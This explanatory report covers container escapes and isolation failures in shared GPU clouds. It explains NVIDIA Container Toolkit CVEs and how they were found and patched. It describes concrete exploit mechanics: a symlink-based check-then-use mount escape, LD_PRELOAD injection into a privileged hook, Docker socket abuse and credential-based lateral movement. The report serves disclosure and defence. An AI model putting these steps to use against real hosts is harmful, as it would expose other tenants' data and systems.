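# Container escapes and customer isolation failures in shared GPU clouds

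## How GPU clouds put several customers on one machine

A GPU cloud rents out computers that carry graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which companies train and run AI models. One server commonly holds eight GPUs, but many customers want only one. Providers therefore often place several customers, or tenants, on the same machine and rely on software to keep them apart. One layer of that software is the container, which packages a program and restricts its view of the machine. In a container escape, a tenant's code gets past those restrictions and gains access to the machine itself. Customers fear that an escape will lead to cross-tenant access, in which one tenant reads or changes another's data. An escape doesn't always lead to cross-tenant access, and a tenant can sometimes reach another's data without an escape, so each needs its own evidence.

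NVIDIA makes the GPUs in most of these clouds and also writes the software that connects them to containers. Its *NCP Software Reference Guide*, written for businesses that build clouds on NVIDIA hardware, uses the term "concurrent multitenancy" when more than one tenant has access to a physical server, or is active on it, at the same time.

### Containers, kernels and virtual machines

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls the hardware, and every other program depends on it for memory, files and network connections, so anyone who controls the kernel also controls those programs.

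A container is a program packaged with the libraries and files it needs. The *Application Container Security Guide*, from the US standards agency NIST, classes containers as a form of operating-system virtualization, though a container is not a separate machine. On Linux, kernel features called namespaces give the program its own view of files, processes and network, while control groups (cgroups) cap the memory and processor time it can use. The program runs as though it had a computer to itself, but all the containers on the host share one kernel.

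A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A hypervisor, such as the KVM software in Linux, divides a physical server into VMs with help from the processor. An attacker who takes over the kernel inside a VM must still get through the hypervisor to reach anyone else's VM. For this reason, Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy* documentation rates containers as a weaker boundary than VMs. Kubernetes is a widely used open-source system for spreading containers over many machines.

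Providers often run containers inside VMs. The "host" is then the VM whose kernel the containers share, and an attacker who escapes a container gets access to that VM but not to the physical server. The same flaw can therefore be serious at one provider and nearly harmless at another, depending on whether other customers have containers in the same VM.

### How a GPU container starts

On a single machine, the customer's request can be one command to Docker, a program for building and running containers. Docker turns the request into a container definition and passes it to containerd, a background service that fetches the image (the packaged files) and manages the container from start to finish. containerd calls runc, a small program that sets up the namespaces and cgroups, then starts the customer's program inside them. Wiz, a cloud security company, describes this chain in its analysis of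 one of several flaws its researchers have found in NVIDIA's container software.

Kubernetes adds a stage before the container runtime takes over. The customer submits a description of a pod, a group of one or more containers that run together, and requests one unit of a resource named nvidia.com/gpu. Every GPU host (a "node", in Kubernetes terms) runs an agent called the kubelet and NVIDIA's device plugin, which has already reported how many GPUs the host has. Once the scheduler has picked a host with a free GPU, the kubelet sends the plugin an "Allocate" request. According to Kubernetes' *Device Plugins* documentation, the reply lists the changes that the container's definition needs, such as device files, directories to mount and environment variables. The kubelet passes the list to containerd or to CRI-O, an alternative to containerd, and the remaining steps up to runc are much the same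 as without Kubernetes. In a newer scheme, the scheduler assigns a particular GPU itself, and a plugin that Kubernetes developers maintain prepares it for the container.

The program still needs access to the GPU, which it reaches through NVIDIA's driver. Part of the driver runs in the host's kernel, and the rest consists of library files that must match the kernel part. A customer who builds an image in advance cannot know which driver version the host will have, so the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which runs on the host, adds the right files when the container starts.

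NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes the toolkit's older route, now called "legacy" mode. A thin wrapper, the NVIDIA Container Runtime, sits between containerd and runc. It adds a hook to the container's definition and passes the definition to the ordinary runc. A hook is a program that runs at a fixed point while a container is starting. After runc creates the container's namespaces, it calls the hook, which reads the definition to find which GPUs the customer should get. The hook then calls a command-line tool that mounts the host's device files, driver libraries and utilities into the container, so that they appear in the container's own file tree. Finally, runc applies the remaining restrictions and then starts the customer's program.

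The hook runs from the host with the host's privileges, but it works on a file tree whose contents the customer chose. As Wiz points out, the restrictions that will apply to the finished container are not yet in force when the hook runs. If a maliciously built image can mislead the hook, the attacker can use it to act with the host's privileges. The flaws researchers have found in the toolkit are variations of this problem.

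The written standard gives hook authors few guarantees. The Open Container Initiative (OCI), an industry body, publishes the specification that runc follows, and Debian's *config.md* is a copy of the relevant chapter. The "prestart" hook, which legacy mode uses, runs before the container's own file tree has become its root directory. According to the chapter, authors of two newer types, "createRuntime" and "createContainer", should count on little beyond the mounts, because the runtime may not yet have applied cgroups or the labels of SELinux and AppArmor, two Linux systems that limit what a program may touch. For years, runc also called prestart hooks at a different point from the one in the specification. *OCI Runtime Spec v1.1* (2023) changed the text to match runc, but by then the prestart hook was already deprecated.

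NVIDIA is moving from the older route to the Container Device Interface (CDI), a standard format for describing what a container needs in order to use a device. CRI-O and containerd can read such a description and apply it directly. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for the toolkit show that version 1.18.0 made CDI the default and deprecated legacy mode without removing it. On Kubernetes, providers usually install the toolkit through NVIDIA's GPU Operator, a bundle of GPU software that has used CDI by default since version 25.10, according to NVIDIA's *Container Device Interface (CDI) and Node Resource Interface (NRI) Plugin Support*.

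CDI bypasses the mounting code behind one of the flaws that Wiz found, but a createContainer hook still runs. This hook is a program from the host that works inside the container's namespaces. Linux can place a container in a user namespace, where the "root" user inside the container counts as an ordinary user outside it. NVIDIA lists as a known issue that its hook fails in pods with user namespaces, because its reduced privileges prevent it from reading the container's definition. Pods with GPUs therefore have to go without a defence that Kubernetes offers to other pods.

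### The main forms of rental

A tenant's exposure to these flaws depends mostly on what the tenant has rented.

| Form of rental | What separates tenants | Who patches the separator |
|---|---|---|
| Whole server ("bare metal") | Separate machines, the provider's network controls, and cleaning of the server between customers | Provider |
| VM with GPU passthrough | The hypervisor | Provider |
| Container on a shared host | The host's kernel, runc, the GPU driver and NVIDIA's toolkit | Provider |
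| Managed service that runs customers' models | Whatever the provider uses underneath, plus the service's own access checks | Provider |

The last column is the same in every row because NVIDIA's *Shared Responsibility Model* gives the operator final responsibility for preventing leaks between tenants, along with control of everything from the host's operating system and virtualization layer up through orchestration. The toolkit's role differs by row. A tenant with a whole server usually installs and patches the operating system, the driver and the toolkit, and a flaw in any of them endangers that tenant's own work. The same usually holds inside a VM with GPU passthrough, where the hypervisor assigns a whole physical GPU to one VM and the VM runs its own driver. On a shared host, the toolkit helps isolate customers from one another, and tenants can only wait for the provider to patch its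 flaws.

According to NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation* guidance, bare metal, where a customer rents a whole server, gives the best isolation at the level of the single machine. It also costs the most, partly because the provider must sanitize each server before the next customer gets it. NVIDIA expects VMs to suit the majority of needs. Among other things, it expects the hypervisor to protect against leaks through memory and the processor's caches.

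Google Cloud notes that all tenants of a multi-tenant Kubernetes cluster share its control plane, the systems that schedule and manage the machines and hold credentials for them. NVIDIA tells its partners to give each tenant that can send commands to the cluster a separate cluster with its own control plane, although the VMs that run these control planes may share physical servers. AWS's *Tenant Isolation* guidance assumes that tenants with such access run untrusted code and recommends a further layer of isolation around each pod, such as a very small VM. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* for cloud partners likewise places tenants in VMs under a hypervisor, so isolation between customers does not rely on the toolkit. There is little evidence on whether providers build what these guides describe.

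In a managed service, the customer may supply only a model, or a container with a model inside, and receive an address for sending queries. The customer sees neither Kubernetes nor the host. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, an account of a later toolkit flaw, places the greatest danger in managed services that run customers' own containers on shared GPU machines. Wiz sells cloud security and benefits from alarm, but the reasoning is sound. Elsewhere, an attacker must first find a way to run code on the target's machines, whereas these services let any paying customer do so.

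### Sharing a single GPU

So far each tenant has had at least one GPU. Providers can also divide a GPU, in four main ways:

- Time-slicing lets workloads take turns on the whole GPU, with no separation of their memory and no protection from one another's faults.
- Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several processes run work on the GPU at the same moment.
- Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides a GPU in hardware into smaller ones, each with its own memory and fault isolation, though laboratory attacks have found leaks between them.
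- vGPU presents one physical GPU to several VMs as virtual GPUs.

A customer may not know whether they are sharing a GPU. Kubernetes normally gives a container exclusive use of the GPU it requests. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* explains that an administrator can use time-slicing to make a machine with one GPU advertise four. Unless the administrator also renames the resource, a customer can make the usual request for one GPU and receive only a share of one. Even containers that each have their own GPU still share the kernel part of the host's driver. Kubernetes' *GPU allocation* documentation lists hardware isolation for a MIG slice, but not for a full GPU used through that driver.

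### From an escape to another customer's data

An attack on a neighbour through a container escape has several steps, and it can fail at each.

The attacker first has to run code in a container on a suitable host. On a service that accepts customers' containers, this takes an account and a means of payment. Elsewhere, the attacker might plant a malicious image where a victim will fetch it. The code must then escape the container, which can give the attacker partial or full access to the host. The first toolkit flaw that Wiz described gave read-only access to the host's files. To take full control, the attacker also had to send commands to Docker through its socket, and would have gained less on a host where no such socket was reachable.

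An attacker with full control of the host can access the files and storage volumes of every container on it, inspect running processes and their memory, and watch network traffic. This exposes only the attacker's own data if the host is a VM with one tenant. When customers share a host, other customers' models may be on the disk or in memory, along with the passwords and access keys their programs use to fetch data from elsewhere. The attacker can sometimes keep using a stolen key after losing access to the host.

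In the last step, the attacker moves from one host to the control plane and the other hosts. Each Kubernetes host stores credentials for its kubelet, and other pods on it may hold broader ones, since monitoring and management tools often need to see the whole cluster. The Kubernetes maintainers warn that a skilled attacker could use these credentials to reach tenants on other hosts, even where the provider gives each tenant its own host. Wiz reports that in tests at some cloud providers, the flaw allowed the full takeover of a cluster shared by several tenants. If the stolen credentials carry few permissions, the attack ends at the first host.

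Some attacks do not require a container escape. By default, all pods in a Kubernetes cluster can talk to one another over an unencrypted network, so if the provider has not changed this, one tenant can reach another's pods without exploiting a software flaw.

The number of tenants a container escape exposes depends on how the host is shared. Suppose a host has eight GPUs and eight tenants, each with one GPU and one container. One escape exposes the other seven tenants. If a single tenant rents the whole host, the same escape exposes no other tenants directly. If the eight tenants each have a VM with GPU passthrough, a container escape also exposes no other tenants, and the attacker must break the hypervisor as well to reach them. If four tenants time-slice each GPU, using containers without separate VMs, the host has 32 tenants and one escape exposes 31.

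Suppose the provider runs 100 such hosts as one cluster, and the attacker finds a credential on the first host that works across the whole cluster. With eight tenants per host, the number of exposed neighbours rises from 7 to 799. With one tenant per host, it rises from 0 to 99, so renting a whole machine does not protect a tenant from a weak control plane. Giving each tenant a separate cluster, as NVIDIA advises, would reduce the number to 0, provided the credential gives no access to anything above the cluster. These figures are upper limits because they assume that every place is taken and that every tenant has something worth stealing on the machine.

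### Neoclouds and NVIDIA's standard software

A neocloud is a newer cloud company, usually smaller than Amazon, Microsoft or Google, whose main business is renting GPUs. Gartner (2026), a market research firm, defines neoclouds as providers built specifically for AI and high-performance work, and expects them to take 20% of a $267 billion AI cloud market by 2030. The news site Verdict names CoreWeave, Lambda, Nebius, Nscale and Crusoe among the leading ones. Many others are little known outside the industry.

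Any company that rents out NVIDIA GPUs needs NVIDIA's driver, and NVIDIA's container toolkit is the obvious choice for running containers on them. The GPU Operator installs most of what a Kubernetes cluster needs. Its *Release Notes* list the device plugin, managers for MIG and vGPU, and plugins that assign GPUs to VMs and to sandboxed containers. The Operator therefore includes the parts for stronger isolation, but a provider has to choose to use them. For companies that rent out whole servers, NVIDIA offers a controller that prepares machines for each tenant and software that separates tenants' networks on a programmable network card. NVIDIA also validates other firms' cloud software against its reference designs, under a program it advertises to prospective partners.

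All of this is optional, and a provider could build its own. But Verdict puts neocloud prices at between a seventh and a half of what the largest clouds charge, and lists quick setup as one attraction. A company that competes on price and speed has little reason to pay engineers to rewrite software that its supplier, which may also be its investor, already provides. The large clouds use the toolkit too, and according to Wiz it underlies many managed AI services across all the major providers. But they can afford to add their own isolation behind it, as Amazon did when it developed Firecracker, its software for very small VMs.

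Some standard software is also designed with a single tenant in mind. Base Command Manager, an NVIDIA product that can install and run Kubernetes clusters, uses one management plane for setting up the cluster and running tenants' work. NVIDIA warns that it does not separate the operator's role from the tenant's, and recommends it for single-tenant clusters. A small provider that uses it for several customers weakens the last barrier in the chain, even if no one has found a flaw in the first.

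## Flaws found in the code of NVIDIA's container software

Between September 2024 and July 2026, NVIDIA disclosed at least seven security flaws in the Container Toolkit. Each has a number in the CVE catalogue, a public register of software flaws that the US non-profit MITRE runs. NVIDIA writes the entries for its own products, so they give the company's account of each flaw. Four matter most for shared GPU clouds: CVE-2024-0132, CVE-2025-23359 (which bypasses the patch for the first), CVE-2025-23266 and CVE-2026-24260.

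### How CVE-2024-0132 works

The flaw lies in a feature that lets containers use newer driver libraries than the host has. Programs built for a recent version of CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for general computation on GPUs, may need these, so image builders can put "compatibility libraries" in a particular folder of the image. When the container started, the toolkit's command-line tool mounted any libraries in that folder into the container's normal library directory, where programs would find them. This should have been harmless because source and destination were both inside the container, but the tool did the mounting from the host, where the container's file tree is one directory among many.

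Wiz's researchers found the flaw by reading the toolkit's public source code. According to Wiz, the tool worked in two stages. In the first, it built a list of paths by searching the folder for names that looked like library files and working out where each one led, following any symbolic links (files that point to another path) and any steps up to a parent directory. It treated the container's root directory as the top of the tree, so no path on the list could lead outside the container. A later filter looked for particular version numbers in the file names. The code did not check that a name belonged to an ordinary file, so a directory with a library's name could also get onto the list.

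For each entry in the list, the tool then appended the stored path to the container's location on the host and had the kernel mount whatever was there, without repeating the check. The kernel looks up a path afresh each time and follows any symbolic links in it. For a program working from the host, a link with enough upward steps leads out of the container's directory tree.

Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, or TOCTOU. To exploit it, an attacker needs something to change the folder after the check and before the mount. The customer's own program can't do this because it hasn't started yet. Wiz's researchers got the toolkit to make the change itself:

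1. The attacker puts two entries in the library folder. One is a directory with a library's name, and the other is an empty ordinary file with another library's name. Both get onto the list. Hidden inside the directory is a symbolic link that has the same name as the ordinary file and points far up the tree.
2. The tool mounts the first entry. At the destination, the attacker has planted a link that leads back to the library folder. The kernel follows it and lays the directory over the folder, which hides the folder's original contents.
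3. The tool moves on to the second entry. The path on its list is the same as before, but the ordinary file is no longer there. In its place is the hidden link.
4. The kernel follows the link up to the host's root directory and mounts that inside the container.

When the customer's program starts, it finds the host's file tree among its own libraries.

The CVE catalogue classes this as a race condition, but the tool's first mount always makes the change that makes its second mount unsafe, so the attacker does not depend on lucky timing. NVIDIA therefore rated the attack's complexity as low. The CVE entry, which MITRE (2024) published on 26 September 2024, covers all toolkit versions up to 1.16.1 in their default configuration. Installations that used CDI were not affected because they never ran this mounting code.

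### From reading files to controlling the host

The mount was read-only, so the attacker needed one more step to change anything on the host. Read access alone would still have been a serious leak on a shared host, because Docker keeps the file trees of all its containers under one host directory.

Docker's background service takes commands through a Unix socket, which looks like a file but passes messages between programs. A read-only mount stops a program from changing files, but the kernel still lets it connect to a socket because connecting doesn't change a file. The service has full rights on the host, and Wiz's researchers used the socket to make it create a "privileged" container, one without the usual restrictions, from which they could write to the host's entire file system.

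Docker was working as designed. Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* quotes Docker's security team, which regards anyone who can send Docker commands as having root-level power over the host. That is reasonable if only trusted programs can reach the socket, but the toolkit's flaw let untrusted programs reach it. Wiz demonstrated the last step only with Docker, although its researchers say the danger applies to container runtime sockets in general. The mount also worked against gVisor, a sandbox that many providers regard as a stronger barrier than an ordinary container.

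### A patch that didn't hold

Wiz reported the flaw to NVIDIA on 1 September 2024, according to a reposted news story, *Nvidia Container Toolkit found to have worrying security flaws*. The story is a weak source, but the date fits Wiz's own account that it discovered the flaw in September. NVIDIA released version 1.16.2, which fixed the flaw, later that month.

According to one line in NVIDIA's release notes, the tool now skips directories and symbolic links when it mounts libraries. This change blocked the disguised directory in step 1 but apparently did not fix the underlying weakness, since the tool still checked a path first and used it later. Anyone who found a different way to change the files in between could still escape the container.

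The first patch was incomplete, and the remaining flaw became CVE-2025-23359. Wiz credits NVIDIA's own security team with noticing the problem, but Trend Micro, a security company, says its researchers found it while reviewing the patch. The Zero Day Initiative, Trend Micro's programme for handling flaw reports, credits Dre Cura of Trend Micro in an advisory of 19 February 2025 and gives 11 February 2025 as the date of the report to NVIDIA. NVIDIA's entry appeared in the catalogue within about a day of that date and already listed a fixed version, so NVIDIA must already have been working on the flaw, and both accounts can be true.

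Less is public about how the bypass works. Trend Micro outlines an attack with two malicious images that share a storage volume through a symbolic link. The attacker runs both, wins a race, reads the host's files and then targets the container runtime's socket, as in the original attack. In that attack, nothing from the image was running while the toolkit did its work. The second container probably removes this limitation, because a program in one container can alter the shared files while the toolkit is preparing the other. This would be an ordinary race condition, which is consistent with NVIDIA rating the complexity of the bypass as high and that of the original as low.

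Providers that installed 1.16.2 on the day of disclosure therefore remained vulnerable to the bypass for another four and a half months. Attackers would have had to discover the bypass themselves, because Wiz withheld the technical details of the original flaw until NVIDIA had fixed both flaws.

Since version 1.17.4, the toolkit no longer mounts compatibility libraries from the image by default. According to NVIDIA's catalogue entry, reproduced in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), this could break applications that relied on the old behaviour, so the company included a setting that restores it. A provider could easily use this setting to fix customers' broken images, but NVIDIA warns that it also removes the protection. NVIDIA suggests that customers who need the libraries instead tell their programs where to look for them, though such images may then run less reliably on hosts with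 different driver versions.

In April 2025, Trend Micro published a report with a headline about an incomplete patch, and much of the text is about continuing risk. The patch was from September 2024, and NVIDIA had released a replacement two months before the report. Trend Micro lists versions up to 1.17.3 as exposed by default, and 1.17.4 as exposed only if someone has used that setting to turn the old feature back on. The company sells software that detects such attacks, and it recommends that software at length in the report. The report was still useful to anyone who had installed the September patch and thought the problem was fixed.

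The report also describes a fault that can take a host out of service. If someone repeatedly creates containers with many mounts of a type shared with the host, Linux can fail to remove those mounts from its list when the containers stop. The list grows until Docker can't start new containers and administrators can't log in. NVIDIA and the developers of Moby, the open-source project behind Docker, had reported the same problem independently. The fault doesn't give an attacker access to anyone's data, but one tenant on a shared host could use it to stop the others' work.

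### CVE-2025-23266: a library from the wrong place

Some customers still needed the compatibility libraries. According to NVIDIA, the next release, version 1.17.5, restored the feature through a dedicated hook named enable-cuda-compat. The next escape, which Wiz named NVIDIAScape, exploited that hook.

The new attack uses environment variables rather than mounts. Environment variables are named settings that a program receives when it starts. Customers often define them in their images, for example to tell a training script where its data is. They are supposed to affect only what runs in the container, but Wiz explains that a createContainer hook inherits the image's variables unless configured not to. The older prestart hook starts with a clean set.

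One of these variables, LD_PRELOAD, makes Linux load a chosen library into a program before the program's own code runs. If an attacker sets it in an image, the toolkit's hook inherits it and loads the library. The hook's working directory is the root of the container's file tree, so it can find a library that the attacker has packed into the image. Because the hook is a privileged process on the host, the attacker's code runs there with the same privileges.

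Wiz's researchers defined such an image in three lines, not counting the library itself. As a demonstration, the library ran a harmless command and wrote the result to a file on the host. The researchers used no Docker socket or second container, and they didn't have to time any changes to files.

Nir Ohfeld and Shir Tamari of Wiz entered the attack in Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest that pays researchers for demonstrating unknown flaws. Wiz says the flaw was reported to NVIDIA at the contest, on 17 May 2025. The Zero Day Initiative, which runs the contest, gives the date as 5 June in *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025). The later date may refer to a formal report that followed the handover at the event. NVIDIA published its bulletin on 15 July, and Wiz published the complete attack two days later, so anyone who first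 heard of the flaw from the bulletin had two days to patch before the attack became easy to copy.

The two flaws need different fixes. CVE-2024-0132 arose because the toolkit looked up the same name twice and relied on both lookups finding the same thing. A safe version has to open the file once and keep it open, or work from a place where no path can lead to the host, which is difficult to get right, as the first patch shows. CVE-2025-23266 arose because the toolkit let the customer choose settings for a hook that ran with the host's privileges. Giving the hook its own settings is enough to prevent this.

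NVIDIA seems to have done that. The release notes for the fixed version, 1.17.8, list no security fix, but they do mention that the toolkit now adds a debugging variable to its hooks. A hook with its own variable no longer has an empty configuration, so it would presumably stop inheriting the image's variables. If this is the fix, the notes gave administrators no reason to update quickly.

A bug in version 1.17.7 of the toolkit caused failures for people who called its command-line tool directly, for instance when they used the cluster scheduler Slurm with the container system Enroot. NVIDIA advised them to stay on 1.17.6, which was vulnerable, until the next release. That release, 1.17.8, fixed both the bug and the vulnerability, but anyone who had pinned their systems to 1.17.6 had to remember to unpin them.

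### Why CDI was no protection this time

Providers that had moved to CDI were safe from the first two flaws but not from CVE-2025-23266, because CDI relies on createContainer hooks, the type that inherits the image's environment variables.

It is less clear which CDI installations were exposed. In the entry published by MITRE (2025), NVIDIA lists the affected versions as everything up to 1.17.7, "(CDI mode only for versions prior to 1.17.5)". This could mean that the flaw affected only CDI mode before 1.17.5 and both modes from then on, or that CDI mode was affected only before 1.17.5. Red Hat, which sells a widely used version of Linux, appears to take the second view. On its page for a related flaw, *CVE-2025-23267*, it treats its AI product as safe because the product uses CDI with a toolkit later than 1.17.5 and doesn't rely on the enable-cuda-compat hook.

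The first reading fits the mechanism better. CDI mode already used hooks of the dangerous type before 1.17.5, whereas legacy mode had none until NVIDIA added enable-cuda-compat. The release notes for 1.17.5 list no change that would have made the CDI hooks safe. Red Hat's product may have been unaffected because of its configuration. On either reading, a provider that ran CDI with version 1.17.4, which had just fixed the earlier flaw, was vulnerable.

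For systems that couldn't be updated immediately, NVIDIA offered a setting that disables the enable-cuda-compat hook. Providers with an older GPU Operator could also configure it to fetch the fixed toolkit without upgrading the whole Operator.

### CVE-2026-24260 and the versions since

The most recent of the four is another check-then-use race. NVIDIA disclosed it on 1 July 2026 for all toolkit versions up to 1.19.0, with code execution among the possible consequences. In the entry, reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026), NVIDIA doesn't say which part of the toolkit contains the race or what an attacker has to do. It also omits the sentence exempting CDI that it included for both earlier races. CDI was the default by then, so many affected installations must have been using it. The omission suggests that CDI users were exposed, but NVIDIA may simply have written a shorter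 entry.

A report dated 22 May 2026 on the *nvidia / nvidia-container-toolkit* page of huntr, a bug-bounty platform, describes a container escape through a check-then-use race in the way CDI hooks follow symbolic links. The platform marks the report as a duplicate, so someone else had already reported the problem. The flaw may be CVE-2026-24260, though nothing on the page links the two.

Version 1.19.1 fixes the flaw. In *CVE-2026-24260* (2026), Red Hat lists its packages as unaffected because they include that version. It offers no workaround that meets its standards for people who can't update. Amazon did not release a repaired package for its own version of Linux until 20 July, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026). Tenable's *NVIDIA Container Toolkit < 1.19.1 TOCTOU* (2026), a check for a widely used vulnerability scanner, listed no known exploits on 6 July.

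NVIDIA has since released versions 1.20.0 and 1.20.1, and its notes for them mention no security flaw. This is weak reassurance, because the notes for 1.17.8 and 1.19.1 didn't mention one either. The release notes also describe two lapses in isolation that never received a CVE number, though neither is an escape. In 1.18.2, NVIDIA fixed a bug that gave a container every GPU on the host when its settings requested none. Until 1.20.0, graphics programs in a container could see GPUs that belonged to someone else.

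### Dates, versions and scores

| | CVE-2024-0132 | CVE-2025-23359 | CVE-2025-23266 | CVE-2026-24260 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to NVIDIA | 1 September 2024 (news story) | 11 February 2025 (Zero Day Initiative), but NVIDIA knew earlier | 17 May 2025 (Wiz) or 5 June 2025 (Zero Day Initiative) | Not public |
| Disclosed | 26 September 2024 | 12 February 2025 | 15 July 2025 | 1 July 2026 |
| Toolkit versions affected | Up to 1.16.1 | Up to 1.17.3 | Up to 1.17.7 | Up to 1.19.0 |
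| Fixed in | 1.16.2 (incompletely) | 1.17.4 | 1.17.8 | 1.19.1 |
| GPU Operator versions affected | Up to 24.6.1 | Up to 24.9.1 | Up to 25.3.0 (NVIDIA) or 25.3.1 (Wiz) | Up to 26.3.1 |
| NVIDIA's severity score | 9.0 | 8.3 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| Other scores | 8.3 (INCIBE) | 8.1 (US National Vulnerability Database) | | 8.3 (AWS) |
| CDI mode exposed | No | No | Yes | Not stated |

NVIDIA is more likely than Wiz to be right about which GPU Operator versions CVE-2025-23266 affects. Wiz lists 25.3.1 as vulnerable, but in the same article it tells users of versions "prior to 25.3.1" how to get the repaired toolkit, which implies that 25.3.1 already includes it.

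The scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. A formula combines judgements about how an attacker reaches the target, how difficult the attack is, what access it requires, whether another person must act, and how much harm follows. Organisations can judge the same flaw differently. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-0132* (2024), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the first flaw at 8.3, below the threshold of 9.0 for "critical". The bypass's score in the US National Vulnerability Database is based on the assumption that the harm stays within the flawed component. That is an odd assumption for a container escape, though one could argue that it holds because the toolkit was already on the host.

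Three of NVIDIA's four scores rest on assumptions that don't fit a cloud that rents out containers. For CVE-2024-0132 and its bypass, NVIDIA assumed that someone other than the attacker has to take part, presumably by running the malicious image. In a shared cloud, the attacker is a customer and can run the image without anyone else's help. Changing that one assumption in the scoring formula raises CVE-2024-0132 from 9.0 to 9.9. NVIDIA also gave CVE-2025-23266 a 9.0, but there it assumed that the attacker must be on a neighbouring network. A customer who can submit an image over the internet doesn't have to be, and with that changed the formula again gives 9.9. Only for CVE-2026-24260, which it scored 8.5, did NVIDIA assume an attacker who has ordinary access, works over the network and needs nobody's help.

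In *CVE-2025-23359*, Red Hat explains that it rated the bypass "important" rather than "critical" because an attack requires someone to deploy an unsigned image made by an attacker, a scenario it calls "not typical". That may be true of a company that runs its own software on its own machines, but providers that sell container hosting to the public routinely run strangers' images. A small provider that uses published scores to decide how quickly to patch may therefore underestimate its risk.

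### Bad design or closer scrutiny?

Seven flaws in under two years could mean that the toolkit's design is unsound or that people have started looking for flaws. Attention certainly increased. Wiz has a continuing research programme on AI infrastructure, Pwn2Own accepted an attack on the toolkit in 2025, and Trend Micro found the bypass by examining a patch, a common way to find further flaws. Snyk's *Symlink Attack* (2025) credits two other researchers, Lei Wang and Min Yao, with CVE-2025-23267, a flaw that NVIDIA disclosed in the same month as NVIDIAScape.

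The huntr page lists 14 reports from August 2025 to May 2026. Ten are still pending, three are duplicates and the researcher withdrew one, so none can be counted as a confirmed flaw. The advertised reward is zero dollars at every level of severity. Some of the reports describe serious escapes, while one is about an installation script that disables a software repository by default.

The number of flaws is therefore poor evidence about the design, but their causes tell us more. If better scrutiny were the whole explanation, one would expect a mixture of unrelated mistakes. Of the seven, six have a public description of some kind:

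- CVE-2024-0132 and its bypass turn on a path inside the container that changes its meaning.
- CVE-2024-0134, which NVIDIA fixed in 1.17.0, let symbolic links that the toolkit created during start-up lead outside the container.
- CVE-2025-23267 is a hook that follows a link planted in the image.
- CVE-2025-23266 is a hook that accepts the image's settings.
- CVE-2026-24260 is another race, and only its general type is public.

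The seventh flaw, CVE-2024-0136, which GCVE dates to January 2025, isn't evidence either way without an account of its cause. In at least five of the other six, a program with the host's privileges handled something the customer had prepared and trusted it too much. The mistakes also occur in different parts of the code. NVIDIA wrote the enable-cuda-compat hook to replace a feature it had just withdrawn for security reasons, and the hook also had a flaw. The design seems to make such mistakes easy. Greater scrutiny explains why they were found when they were.

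NVIDIA's own fixes suggest that its engineers see the problem similarly. Several of them concern ldconfig, which updates the index of libraries in a container. The toolkit runs the host's copy of ldconfig on the container's files, which gives a malicious image a chance to interfere with a host program. In version 1.17.3, NVIDIA stopped images from supplying their own ldconfig by default and began running a temporary copy of the host's. It extended this precaution to the corresponding hook in 1.17.5, and in 1.17.7 it moved that hook into isolated namespaces, expressly to improve security. Unlike a patch for a single flaw, these changes reduce what an attacker can gain from future flaws.

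Such hardening can break containers, which gives providers a reason to delay updates. NVIDIA had to release 1.17.1 straight after the symbolic-link fix in 1.17.0 because certain links in customers' images were preventing containers from starting. Later changes to the ldconfig hook stopped containers from starting under gVisor until NVIDIA corrected the problem in 1.20.1.

NVIDIA has been replacing the design, which is the best argument against calling it unsound. CDI avoids the code behind the first two flaws, and since it became the default in version 1.18.0, NVIDIA has disclosed only CVE-2026-24260, which it considers harder to exploit than NVIDIAScape. But CDI still uses hooks that run from the host. As long as a privileged program on the host has to prepare an untrusted customer's file tree, more flaws may well be found.

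### From a default installation to other customers

The evidence for CVE-2024-0132 and CVE-2025-23266 is about as strong as this field offers. Wiz published working attacks for both, NVIDIA accepted and repaired the flaws, and the Zero Day Initiative has its own record of the attack on CVE-2025-23266. A customer who could run an image of their choice on a default installation of an affected version could escape the container. Escaping through CVE-2025-23266 gave the attacker full control of the host immediately, and escaping through CVE-2024-0132 did so if the attacker could reach Docker's socket. The evidence for CVE-2025-23359 is Trend Micro's outline and NVIDIA's acceptance of it. For CVE-2026-24260, there is little evidence beyond NVIDIA's own statement.

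Public databases contain little information about whether anyone has used these attacks on a real cloud. The US cybersecurity agency CISA adds a note on exploitation to entries in the CVE catalogue. Its note for CVE-2025-23266 is "none", but it is dated 18 July 2025, one day after Wiz published the complete attack, and few people would have noticed an attack by then. In November 2026 the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a statistical model, put the chance of someone trying to exploit CVE-2025-23359 within 30 days at about 3.7%. That is higher than for roughly nine in ten catalogued flaws, but the forecast is for the internet as a whole and is not specific to GPU clouds.

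The toolkit's code also doesn't show whether customers share a host. A provider that gave each customer a separate VM could have run version 1.16.1 for months without this flaw exposing one customer to another. If several customers shared a host, the bypass remained a risk until February 2025, even if the provider had patched on the first day. Researchers had to rent machines and test them to find out how a provider separated its customers.

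## Live tests that broke AI platforms through their own configuration

Wiz's researchers were testing live services before they found the first toolkit flaw. By April 2024 they had used ordinary accounts at three companies that run AI models for customers, and on each platform they got from their own model or job to systems that served other customers. They relied mostly on settings that the platforms' engineers had chosen or left at their defaults, and didn't need a flaw in NVIDIA's software. The companies fixed what Wiz reported that year, but testers have since found similar mistakes at other hosts.

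### Hugging Face: a model file that ran code

Hugging Face runs a very large public library of AI models. Users can upload a model and try it through the Inference API, which runs it on the company's infrastructure.

A model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which are harmless in themselves. But many models come as pickle files, the Python programming language's format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and these can call any function the file's author chooses. Python's documentation warns users about this, but PyTorch, one of the main libraries for building models, uses the format despite the warning.

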